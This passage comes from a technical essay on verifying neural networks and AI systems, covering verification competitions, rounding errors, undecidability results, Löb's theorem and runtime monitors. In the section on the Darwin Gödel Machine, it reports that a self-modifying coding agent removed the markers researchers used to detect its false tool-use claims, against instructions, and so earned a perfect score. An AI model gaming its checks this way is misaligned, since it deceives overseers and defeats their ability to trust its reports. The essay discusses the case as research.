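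y ≤ (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1,

which can still be as large as 3. The verifier has to split this branch again, on the sign of x₁ − x₂, and then finds that y is at most 2 in both halves. It has examined three cases instead of four. The saving grows with the size of the network, because closing one branch early can rule out billions of combinations at once.

In a deeper network, the verifier carries linear bounds from layer to layer. It needs lower bounds as well as upper ones, since a later layer may multiply a unit's output by a negative weight. For any α between 0 and 1, the line αz never rises above ReLU(z), so the verifier can choose any slope in that range. A poor choice can loosen the bound but cannot make it false. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* how the leading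 tool, α,β-CROWN, adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent, much as a training algorithm adjusts weights. The tool also builds each branch's conditions into the bounds and processes many branches in parallel on a graphics processor.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has taken place every year since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025. In 2026, eleven teams entered 13 tools. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one.

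α,β-CROWN won again on the main set of 3,373 problems. It solved 94% of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A new tool called Vibecheck came a close second and had no penalties. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had created it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. These are some of the winner's results:

| Task | Parameters in each network | Problems | Proved | False |
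|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Classifying photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Classifying small images with a vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |

Three tools solved every ACAS Xu problem within a limit of about two minutes each. In 2017, some of these problems had taken days, and Reluplex could not solve others. The traffic-sign results are more worrying, because the best verifier proved none of the 45 robustness properties and found inputs that violated 36 of them.

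The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16, from 2014, is the largest network in the competition, but some of its problems allow only one pixel to change. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, yet the winner left 77 of their 200 problems unsolved. Transformers are harder because they contain an operation called attention, which multiplies quantities that all depend on the input. This means the network is not piecewise linear, so straight lines fit it less closely.

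Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. The proofs may be correct, but the organisers generally don't know the true answers, so they can penalise a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. The designers of this test had already removed most images with easily found counterexamples. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition.

Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report that one network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, labelled 83.5% of the test images correctly. α,β-CROWN proved that its labels for 66.0% of the images were both correct and robust to changes of 2/255. For changes of 8/255, the figures for a similar network were 57.2% and 35.5%. Networks trained only for accuracy label about 95% of these images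 correctly.

### Language models

Verifiers cannot yet handle a whole language model of any practical size. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) had to bound the layers of GPT-2 one at a time, and *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives bounds for attention in GPT-2's first two layers. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the version in these experiments has 124 million parameters. Some openly published language models now have about a trillion.

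Even a much faster verifier would need a suitable set of inputs, X. The changes to an image form a simple box, with a lower and an upper limit for each brightness value, but text has no equivalent. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word-fragments, there are about 10^47 texts only ten fragments long. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model would, in the worst case, have to try every text in the set. A verifier that reads the weights might avoid this, but it needs a compact description of the texts.

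Embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent words or sentences, can provide such a description. Ladner and Althoff drew the smallest convex shape around the embeddings of a word's synonyms, which gives a continuous region that a verifier can work with. Swapping a single word for a synonym changed GPT-2's prediction of the next word-fragment in 21% of their tests. These changes may not all have been mistakes, since a different word can reasonably lead to a different continuation. Local robustness is therefore a less natural goal for a model that writes text than for one that labels images.

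The competition does include a test with sentences, such as requests for medical advice. A language model turns each sentence and several paraphrases of it into lists of 30 numbers, and the test's designers draw a box around these lists. The verifier then checks whether a small network, with about 4,000 parameters, labels every point in the box correctly. α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 problems, and in 662 of them the network mislabeled at least one point. In the rest, the proof covers the small network but not the language model that produces its inputs, and a new paraphrase might fall outside the box.

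### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a statistical certificate and works on networks of any size. It makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common label. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter worked out its exact guarantee in 2019.

Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the winning label has probability p, which is more than one half. If someone shifts the input by a distance r, the noisy copies shift too, but for small r the old and new copies still largely overlap. In the worst case, the probability of the winning label falls to

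Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. This stays above one half as long as r is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, for example, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, so the label cannot change within a distance of 0.32.

Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in brightness, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The limit would allow one brightness value to change by nearly a third of the scale. But if the change is spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a VGG-16 input image, each can change by only about a fifth of one step on a 255-step scale.

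Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the system estimates it from samples and uses a cautious lower limit. Cohen and his colleagues used 100,000 samples for each image and accepted a 0.1% chance that the certificate was wrong. The certificate applies to the vote, not to the original network, so a product that relies on it has to run the network many times and take the vote for each decision.

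### Small regions and missing definitions

Both kinds of guarantee cover only a small region around a chosen input. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 brightness values. If each can stay the same or move one step up or down, the region contains 3^3072 images, or about 10^1465. That is far more than any test could cover, but there are about 10^7398 possible images of that size. Proofs for a million test images would still cover almost none of the possible images. Most of the rest are noise that no camera would record, so they need no proof, but no formula separates them from the images that a camera might record.

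Local robustness also does not guarantee that the label is right. If a network mistakes a pedestrian for a lamp post, a proof may show that it makes the same mistake on every nearby image.

Verification often covers input changes unlike those that occur in practice. *Science of Safe AI* criticises robustness research for concentrating on small numerical changes to pixels when the real threats include rain, fog and people altering the scene. Some tests use more realistic kinds of change, but make them very small. In one part of the 2026 competition, the verifier has to show that an indoor robot recognises an object even if its camera moves, but the movement may be as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

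To prove that a car's camera system always detects pedestrians, engineers would need the input set X to be the set of all images that show a pedestrian, and nobody can define that set formally. They could use another network to decide which images belong to X, but that network would also make mistakes, and the proof would show only that the two networks agree.

A partial substitute is to describe the scene and have a second network generate the image. In a set of competition problems from Stony Brook University, a generator takes a distance and four other numbers and produces an image of a vehicle that far ahead. Another network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier treats the two as one network with five inputs and tries to prove that the estimate is always close to the true distance. This specification is about the content of an image, and α,β-CROWN proved it in 8 of 21 problems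 and found counterexamples in 12. The proofs cover only images that the generator can produce. Applying them to real cameras relies on the domain assumption that the cameras produce similar images, which needs separate evidence.

### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Most proofs about networks treat their weights and sums as real numbers with unlimited precision, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2^24 + 1 − 2^24. The answer should be 1, but 32-bit floating-point arithmetic gives 0 because 2^24 + 1 needs one more binary digit than the format can store. Subtracting before adding gives the correct answer.

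The order of operations therefore matters, and it can vary with the hardware, the software and even between runs, since parallel processors may finish their parts of a sum in a different order. Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier can be sound for the real-number network and still give false bounds for the deployed one. Using exact arithmetic inside the verifier doesn't help, because the proof would still apply only to the real-number network. They also built networks whose behavior depended on the order or precision of the arithmetic, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks.

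Such networks are deliberately sabotaged, whereas rounding errors in an ordinary network are usually tiny. If a proof shows that the winning label's score is ahead by more than the largest possible rounding error, it also holds for the deployed network. But someone has to calculate that error for the actual hardware and software, and many of the hardest problems have almost no margin.

Rounding can also break a property that looks obvious. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, a function in some networks that divides x by 1 + |x|. With exact arithmetic, SoftSign never falls as x rises, but with 32-bit numbers it sometimes does. Engineers could account for rounding by verifying the network's actual code with tools for ordinary software, but earlier attempts had mixed results.

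The competition has had trouble with rounding too. Its organisers used to accept counterexamples whose inputs fell slightly outside the allowed range, so one tool could prove a property while another disproved a slightly different one, and both could be marked correct. Since 2026 the input has to meet the specification exactly. If the output misses the specification by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but the organisers don't use the result to penalise a tool that claimed a proof.

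### Checking the verifiers

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim of proof is harder to check, and verifiers make mistakes. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools received at least one penalty for a wrong answer or a missing counterexample. One tool received 955 penalties, mostly because of a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, received 94. Another tool, SobolBox, reports a property as proved when sampling finds no violation. Its developer describes these results as unsound, but they earned points unless another tool found a counterexample.

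Researchers have designed tests that catch such errors. One set consists of logical puzzles with known answers, encoded as ReLU networks, so the organisers know which properties are true. Another, SoundnessBench, contains networks with hidden counterexamples that the usual search methods are likely to miss. The α,β-CROWN team proposed SoundnessBench, and their tool received its only penalty there.

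A few researchers have proved that the verification software itself is correct. In 2025 James Tobler and colleagues wrote a program in Dafny that certifies robustness, and proved its code correct. The program relies on a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) examines how rounding affects such certificates.

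The other approach is to make the verifier produce a proof that a simpler program can check, as a proof assistant's kernel does. For the claim that y is at most 2.5, the proof would list the three cases from the branch-and-bound search and the inequalities that settle each one. The checker would confirm that the cases cover every input and that the arithmetic is right, without repeating the search. Omri Isac and colleagues had a verifier produce such proofs in 2022, and Ladner and colleagues hope that the competition will eventually require them. With such proofs, people would no longer have to trust the verifier, but a proof about real numbers would still need a separate argument about rounding.

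## Limits set by logic and computational complexity

Network verifiers run out of time on some problems, which a faster computer or a better method may solve later. Other limits follow from mathematical theorems, and no future computer will remove them. Several recent papers conclude from such theorems that nobody can verify an advanced AI system. Most of the theorems are correct, but the conclusions often go well beyond what they prove.

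### Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program eventually stops on that input. Suppose such a program, H, existed. We could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, loops forever if H predicts that D will stop, and stops if H predicts that D will loop forever. H would be wrong about D in either case, so H cannot exist.

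Henry Gordon Rice extended this result in 1953 to nearly every question about what programs do. His theorem concerns properties of the function a program computes, meaning which output, if any, it gives for each input. If at least one program has such a property and at least one lacks it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

To prove this, suppose an algorithm R decides such a property, P. Programs that never stop on any input all compute the same function, which has no outputs at all. We can assume that this function lacks P, because otherwise we could use the opposite property, "not P", which R also decides. Choose any program G that has P. To find out whether a program M stops on an input i, write a new program N that does the following:

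1. Run M on i and ignore the result.
2. Run G on whatever input N received, and return G's output.

If M stops on i, N computes the same function as G, so N has P. If M runs forever, N never reaches the second step, so it lacks P. R's output for N would therefore determine whether M stops on i. Turing proved that no algorithm can determine this for every M and i, so R cannot exist.

For a safety example, let G be a program that always outputs a forbidden command. N then outputs the command if and only if M stops. Anyone who could always tell whether a program will ever output the command could therefore solve Turing's problem.

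The theorem rules out a single method that gives the right answer for every program, but it still allows proofs about particular programs, such as Hoare's proof about division. It also allows a sound verifier that sometimes returns "don't know", and a method that works on every program in a restricted class, such as programs whose loops all have a fixed number of passes. Engineers who want a proof don't have to deal with arbitrary programs, because they can write a program with the proof in mind and change it if the verifier fails.

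Rice's theorem implies that, for any fixed and sound set of axioms, some safe programs have no proof of safety. Otherwise we could decide whether any program is safe by searching at the same time for a proof of safety and for an input that makes it output the forbidden command, because one of the searches would always succeed. Developers can still choose to use only programs that have a proof.

### Why networks are decidable but hard to verify

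A single pass through a ReLU network performs a fixed number of simple operations and then stops, so Rice's theorem, which concerns arbitrary programs, does not apply. Any question about linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs is decidable by checking each combination of active and inactive units, though the number of combinations can be enormous.

Katz and colleagues argued in their Reluplex paper that verifying properties of neural networks with ReLU activations is NP-complete. In 2021, Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange repaired some flaws in the proof and showed that the problem remains NP-complete even for networks with a single hidden layer.

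A yes-or-no question belongs to the class NP if somebody with the right evidence can quickly confirm a "yes". "Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Here the question is whether a counterexample exists, and the evidence is a list of which units are active. With this list the network becomes a linear formula, and standard methods can quickly find a counterexample that matches the list. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a quick method for any of them would give a quick method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method or proved that there is none.

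To see why verification is this hard, consider a logic puzzle whose variables are each 0 (false) or 1 (true). The aim is to make every clause on a list true at once. A ReLU network can calculate whether a clause is true:

- "a or b" has the value 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), which is 0 if a and b are both 0, and 1 if either is 1.
- "a or not b" has the value 1 − ReLU(b − a), which is 0 only if a is 0 and b is 1.

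A network's inputs can also be fractions, but the formula x − ReLU(2x − 1) detects them, since it gives 0 when x is 0 or 1 and a positive number in between. We can then use a verifier to try to prove that the clauses never all equal 1 when this formula gives 0 for every input. Any counterexample is a solution to the puzzle. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every puzzle of this type, and Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that these puzzles are NP-complete.

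This result is about the hardest cases. Engineers routinely solve logic problems with huge numbers of variables when they check circuit designs, and the best network verifiers solve most of the problems in their yearly competition. NP-completeness is a good reason not to expect a method that is fast on every network, but it is little help in predicting how hard a particular network will be to verify.

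### Loops, memory and tools

A language model runs its network once for each word fragment, adds the fragment to the text, and repeats until it produces an end marker. As Melo, Máximo and colleagues point out in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), the marker is not guaranteed to appear, so developers stop the loop after a fixed number of steps. An AI agent adds an outer loop, in which the model can run other programs and read their results. If the agent can write and run any program and store unlimited data, it can imitate any computer program, and Rice's theorem applies to it.

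Every real computer has finite memory, and one with M bits has at most 2^M states. If it runs for more than 2^M steps without new input, it must have repeated a state and will never stop. Whether a program stops is therefore decidable in principle on any real computer, but a single megabit of memory allows 2^1,000,000 states, a number about 301,000 digits long. Melo and colleagues suggest 2^80 states, about a trillion trillion, as the limit of what is tractable.

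Some undecidable questions become decidable when the number of steps is limited. For example, whether an agent can send a particular message within its first 100 steps is decidable if each step, including any program the agent runs, has a time limit and there are only finitely many possible inputs. The question may still be far too large for any verifier to settle.

### Undecidable alignment

An AI system is aligned if it does what people intend. Melo and colleagues assume that a "judge" already exists, a program that takes an input and an output and returns true if the output is acceptable. They use Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can determine, for every AI program, whether the judge would accept all its outputs. Their sketch of the proof omits the step about programs that never stop, but the result is correct.

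Melo and colleagues do not conclude that aligned AI is impossible. They recommend building systems from components and operations already proved safe, instead of trying to verify an arbitrary system afterwards. They also propose a filter that runs the judge on each output and replaces any rejected output with a harmless default. If the original system always stops, the filtered system provably satisfies the judge. But they acknowledge that writing the judge is the hardest part. For example, nobody has a program that correctly decides whether a piece of medical advice is harmful.

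Their other main claim is that alignment becomes decidable once a system is guaranteed to stop. This is true only if the size of its inputs is also limited. For any program M, let N be a program that receives a whole number k, runs M for k steps, and outputs a forbidden command if M has stopped by then. N always stops, but it outputs the command for some value of k exactly when M eventually stops, so no algorithm can decide, for every such N, whether it is safe.

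Melo and colleagues also suggest giving an AI system a goal in which the penalty for running rises until it exceeds any possible reward, which they write guarantees that the system will stop. The penalty gives the system a reason to stop only if it pursues that goal, and a trained system may pursue a different one, which is the problem they set out to address. A step counter that switches the system off is more reliable.

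*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* goes further, concluding from Turing's and Gödel's theorems that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave unpredictably. An agent that can run any program does raise some questions that no algorithm can answer for every input. But other facts about the same agent may be easy to prove, for example that it cannot write to a disk it has no permission to use.

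### The argument from Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record will print it.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, applies this idea to records of what an AI system does. Each record x contains an input, the system's output and a policy, and P(x) means that the output complies with the policy. Hasan proves that for any sound set of axioms, there is a value of n above which no statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n" can be proved from those axioms.

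The proof is by contradiction. Suppose such statements had proofs for arbitrarily large n. We could write a program that searches through all possible proofs until it finds a proof of a statement of this form, then prints the x in that statement. The program needs some fixed amount of code plus the number n, which takes only about 20 bits to write when n is a million. For large enough n, the program is therefore shorter than n bits. But it prints x, which is supposed to need a program longer than n bits.

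This is essentially a theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974, with P(x) added. The theorem rules out proofs that a record is both compliant and above a given complexity, but a verifier only has to prove that the record is compliant. Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant record above that complexity therefore does not follow.

Suppose a policy requires the output to be the sum of two numbers in the input, and each number has a million random digits. The record of the input and output is very complex, but a verifier can add the numbers and confirm the answer in a fraction of a second. It doesn't need to prove that the digits have high complexity, which it cannot do. Whenever a program can check compliance, a verifier can certify every compliant record by running that program. If no program can, some compliant records may lack a proof, but that limit follows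 from results like Gödel's and Rice's rather than from the complexity of the records.

Hasan recommends that AI systems attach a proof of compliance to each output. This is sensible, but it relies on proofs that Hasan concludes do not exist.

### The "Alignment Trap"

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes the broader claim that safe and highly capable AI faces five separate mathematical barriers. The most solid concerns how long verification takes. Yao considers systems flexible enough to calculate any logical formula with m true-or-false inputs and, given such a formula, builds a system that acts safely whenever the formula is true. This system is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for every input. Deciding whether it is true for every input is coNP-complete. Such problems are the counterparts of NP-complete problems, except that "no" answers, rather than "yes" answers, have evidence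 that is quick to check.

The theorem is correct, but like the result on ReLU networks, it is about the worst case. Yao argues that the worst case is the right one to consider because a capable AI system will search for rare situations in which its safeguards fail. This is a good reason to want a proof that covers every input, but it does not show that the system itself will be among the hardest to verify. A system could contain a deliberately hidden fault, and Yao describes one protected by cryptography, but developers can refuse to use a system they cannot verify.

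Yao also claims that the barrier remains if we accept a small error rate, such as one in a billion. But the proof covers only error rates below 2^−m, which means less than one error across all possible inputs. Once m reaches 30, one in a billion is above that limit, so the theorem no longer applies. If we test about three billion random inputs and find no failures, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in a billion for inputs drawn the same way. This would take a lot of computation and is not a proof, but the time required does not double with each extra input bit.

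Another of the five barriers depends on an error. Yao claims that networks that are safe with some margin to spare occupy zero volume in the space of possible weights, so training would almost never find one. The proof starts from a safe network and assumes that an arbitrarily small change to its weights can bring the margin below the required level. But the margin varies continuously with the weights, so if it is twice the required level, a small enough change will leave it above that level.

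For example, suppose a network with one weight computes y = ReLU(wx) for x between 0 and 1, and an output is safe if it is below 1. Every w between −0.5 and 0.5 keeps y at or below 0.5, so the safe weights include an interval of length 1. In Yao's experiment, 0.372% of 50,000 random policies met his safety threshold. Safe policies were therefore rare, but this is no evidence that their volume is zero. Yao reports that a formal check of the main theorems in Lean was in progress, and Lean would not accept this step of the proof.

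The paper's central argument is less technical. Developers use machine learning because they can't write down all the rules for a task, but Yao argues that teaching a system to be safe takes examples that only a complete list of rules could supply. This overlooks that people can often recognise an example without knowing the rule, as when they label photographs of pedestrians. The lack of a complete specification is a serious problem for proof, but it doesn't make safety logically contradictory.

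### The Gödel machine

A proof about a system may no longer hold once the system changes. Ken Frith had this worry about learning systems in 2000. One response is to allow a change only after proving that it is an improvement. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a system that would do this for changes to any part of its own software.

The machine starts with an ordinary program for acting in the world and a second program that searches for proofs. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its starting software, what is known about its environment, and its goal. The usual goal is to maximise the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life:

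u = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T)],

where r is the reward at each time step, t is the present, T is the end of the machine's life, and E stands for the expected value. The proof searcher looks for a new piece of code together with a proof that running it now would give a higher u than leaving the software as it is. When it finds such a pair, the machine runs the code, which may rewrite anything, including the proof searcher.

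If the software is left as it is, the search continues and may find a better change later. The proof therefore has to show that adopting the new code is better than waiting. For this reason Schmidhuber calls each change globally optimal, given the axioms and the machine's resources.

The guarantee depends on the axioms. If they misdescribe the environment, a change with a valid proof may do harm. If the reward omits something people care about, the machine may prove that sacrificing it is an improvement. The machine must also ignore every improvement it cannot prove. Schmidhuber argues that this should not worry us because, without a proof, "humans cannot do much either". But engineers constantly adopt improvements based on tests. Proofs of the kind the machine needs may be extremely rare for a complicated program in a poorly understood environment.

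### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Another difficulty arises when the new version of a system will also act on proofs. Suppose a "parent" agent wants to build a more capable "child" that takes an action only after proving the action safe. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, explain why the parent can't check everything the child would do. If it could, it would already know the child's choices, and the child would not be any smarter. The parent must instead argue in general terms that the child's actions will be safe because the child acts only on proofs of safety and whatever it proves is true.

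Suppose both agents use the same set of axioms, T. Write □φ for "T proves φ". To complete the argument, the parent must prove in T that

□φ → φ

for every statement φ of the form "this action is safe". In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ itself.

His proof uses four facts about any T that includes ordinary arithmetic. If T proves a statement, it also proves that it does so. T proves that its proofs combine in the usual way, so that □(φ → χ) and □φ together imply □χ. T also proves that □φ implies □□φ. A method of Gödel's gives a sentence ψ that is equivalent in T to "□ψ → φ". Now suppose T proves □φ → φ.

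1. T proves ψ → (□ψ → φ), by the definition of ψ.
2. T therefore proves that this implication has a proof, and by combining proofs it gets □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ).
3. Since □ψ implies □□ψ, this simplifies to □ψ → □φ.
4. Together with the assumption □φ → φ, this gives □ψ → φ.
5. But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ.
6. T therefore proves □ψ, and by step 4 it proves φ.

If the parent could prove that the child's safety proofs are always right, T would prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones. If the parent could prove this for the child's proofs of all statements, T would prove 0 = 1, and from that it would prove everything.

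The child may still be safe even though the parent cannot establish its safety in this way. The theorem also doesn't prevent ordinary verification. Someone who checks a program with Lean has to believe that Lean's axioms are sound, but Lean doesn't have to prove that they are.

### Partial solutions

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this "Löbian obstacle" in 2013 and gave several partial solutions. In the simplest, the parent uses stronger axioms than the child. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same principle about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can trust a child that uses T₉₉, but each generation must have weaker axioms than the one before. After 100 generations, the descendant uses T₀ and has no added principle left to drop.

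Benya Fallenstein devised another approach, which lets every generation use the same axioms. These include a whole number, κ, whose value is left unspecified. If κ is greater than 0 and the axioms prove a statement about κ, the agent may conclude that the statement holds for κ − 1. A later post on the forum LessWrong, *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, extends this method, and a comment there explains that such an agent can always build another like itself. However, the agent's trust is conditional on κ being greater than 0. The agent can never prove this, because by Löb's theorem its axioms would then prove everything.

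In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein still listed the obstacle as an open problem. They expected practical AI systems to reason with probabilities but reported that many of the difficulties also appeared in early versions of probabilistic logic. Stuart Armstrong had pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this observation. In its framework, an agent trusts its later self if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify that self.

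Their simplest result is about an agent that chooses a complete policy in advance, with an action for every possible observation. They assume that only the agent's outward behaviour affects how well it does. For any policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it and has the same value, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that has decided everything at the start has no later decisions to trust.

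Demski and colleagues also prove a result for an agent that chooses its actions one at a time and knows only the rule by which it will choose later. This result needs much stronger assumptions. Each self-modification may change only one response, and the agent must be able to judge the value of its best future action before it knows which action that is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They call their results sketches. Even a complete theorem of this kind would be useful for safety only if the agent's goals and methods were good to begin with, because it would show only that the agent keeps them.

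### From proof to testing

In 2025 Jenny Zhang and colleagues replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with tests. Their Darwin Gödel Machine is a collection of coding agents, each consisting of a fixed language model and the software that directs it. At each step the system picks an agent from the collection and has it rewrite its own software. The new agent then attempts a set of programming tasks. The system keeps it if it still works as a coding agent, even if it is weaker than others, because its descendants may turn out better. Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%.

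The system made progress that a search for proofs could not have made, since nobody has axioms from which to prove that a new editing tool will help a language model fix bugs. But the tests measured only what their designers had thought to measure. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to reduce how often agents falsely claimed to have used a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect these false claims, despite instructions not to.

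### Proofs for small changes

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, argues that a self-improving system needs proofs because tests of this kind will eventually fail. He considers a "gate" that accepts or rejects each proposed change. At step n, the gate accepts an unsafe change with probability δₙ and a safe one with probability TPRₙ (the "true positive rate"). He wants the sum of the δₙ to be finite, so that the total risk stays limited, and the sum of the TPRₙ to be infinite, so that the system never stops accepting changes.

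For a gate that classifies changes by their measured features, Scrivens uses the inequality

TPRₙ ≤ C × δₙ^β,

where C and β depend on how much safe and unsafe changes resemble each other, and β is less than 1. If β is 2/3 and the risk falls as 1/n², for example, TPRₙ is at most C/n^(4/3), and the sum of these limits is finite. The gate will therefore almost certainly stop accepting safe changes at some point. This argument works for any risk that falls as 1/n^p with p greater than 1, but Scrivens notes that some slower schedules escape it. He also calculates what a classifier can achieve in a limited time. In one example with a million steps and a total risk of 1, it accepts at most about 87 safe changes, compared with about 500,000 for a verifier.

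The verifier in this comparison starts with a controller already shown to be safe on a fixed list of scenarios, where it always stays at least a distance m from any obstacle. Suppose that changing the controller's parameters by a distance d never moves its path by more than L × d. Any change smaller than m/L is then safe, because the path cannot move far enough to reach an obstacle. The verifier accepts changes inside this ball of radius m/L and rejects all others. The proof is sound only for the listed scenarios, so a new obstacle would require a new check.

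The comparison with classifiers is less fair than it looks because Scrivens assumes that any set of changes a classifier might accept will include unsafe ones if it includes safe ones. The ball contains only safe changes, so this assumption is false for a gate that can measure how far the parameters have moved. A classifier with access to that distance could apply the same rule as the verifier. The verifier's advantage therefore comes from the information it has, including the prior proof about the first controller.

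Scrivens also tested the method on GPT-2, with 147,456 adjustable parameters. He defined a change as safe if it did not double the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text. All 50 changes he tried inside the ball were safe, but so were 92 of the 100 outside it. The guarantee depends on L, which he estimated from changes in 100 random directions and multiplied by five as a precaution. With so many parameters, random directions may easily miss the most harmful one. He also derived limits for language models mathematically. For a model with the dimensions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, these limits allow only about two training steps.

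The 500,000 accepted changes are not necessarily improvements either, because the calculation counts every safe change, including useless ones. A system can accept any number of changes inside the ball without moving further than m/L from where it started. Scrivens mentions experiments in which the system moves through a chain of balls, but before each move somebody must show that the new centre is safe, with a margin in every scenario.

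## Proving a machine safe when one of its parts is learned

Engineers who cannot verify a learned component can sometimes prove something about the machine that contains it. In October 2000 Harper listed three options for engineers whose customer wanted AI in a safety-critical product straight away. The best was to redesign the system without the AI. If the customer refused, they should isolate the AI behind conventional components or fit interlocks, which block an action unless some condition holds (a lift, for example, cannot move with its doors open). If no reasonable interlock was possible, they should withdraw from the project. Harper quoted Ladkin, who interpreted the British Computer Society's code of practice to mean that engineers must tell a customer when something is beyond the state of the art and may refuse a contract that asks for it.

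Later researchers have mostly tried to isolate the AI. A conventional component, simple enough to verify, watches the learned controller and overrides it when necessary. The proof covers the conventional component and the physics of the machine. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) that the proof gets no harder as the learned controller grows more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat it when the controller changes. This partly answers Ken Frith's worry about learning systems, because the controller can keep learning as long as the component that overrides it stays the same.

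### A car that can always stop

Suppose a learned controller is driving a car toward a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond and then slow the car by 5 m/s every second. The car travels 10 metres before the brakes respond and 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres while braking, which makes 50 metres in all. At any speed v,

stopping distance = 0.5v + v²/10.

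A runtime monitor is a simple component that checks a condition while a system runs and switches to a safe action if the condition fails. This one compares the gap ahead with the stopping distance and applies the brakes before the gap becomes too short. The car then stops in time whatever the learned controller commands.

But the monitor has only a measurement of the gap. If the measurement can be wrong by 5 metres, a reading of 55 metres may mean a true gap of 50, so the monitor has to brake at 55. If it checks ten times a second, the car also moves 2 metres between checks, so braking has to start at a reading of 57 metres, or a little earlier if the controller might be accelerating the car.

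On ice the brakes may slow the car by only 2 m/s every second, which makes the stopping distance 10 + 20²/(2 × 2) = 110 metres. The proof is still valid, but it no longer applies to this car, which will hit the obstacle at about 15 m/s if it starts to brake 50 metres away. Engineers could add a sensor for slippery roads, but the proof would then rely on that sensor too. They could instead assume ice everywhere, but the monitor would then require a reading of at least 115 metres at this speed even on a dry road.

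The proof depends on these domain assumptions:

- The sensor detects every obstacle and measures the gap to within 5 metres.
- The speed reading is correct.
- The brakes respond within 0.5 seconds and slow the car by at least 5 m/s every second.
- The obstacle does not move toward the car.

None of them mentions the learned controller. But if the sensor is a camera and a trained network interprets its images, the proof still depends on a learned component.

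Harper suggested using historical records to estimate how often the environment would exceed such limits. If roads were too icy once every 100,000 hours of driving, for example, he saw little point in making the system's own failures rarer than about one per million hours, because the ice would already account for most of the risk.

### Backup controllers

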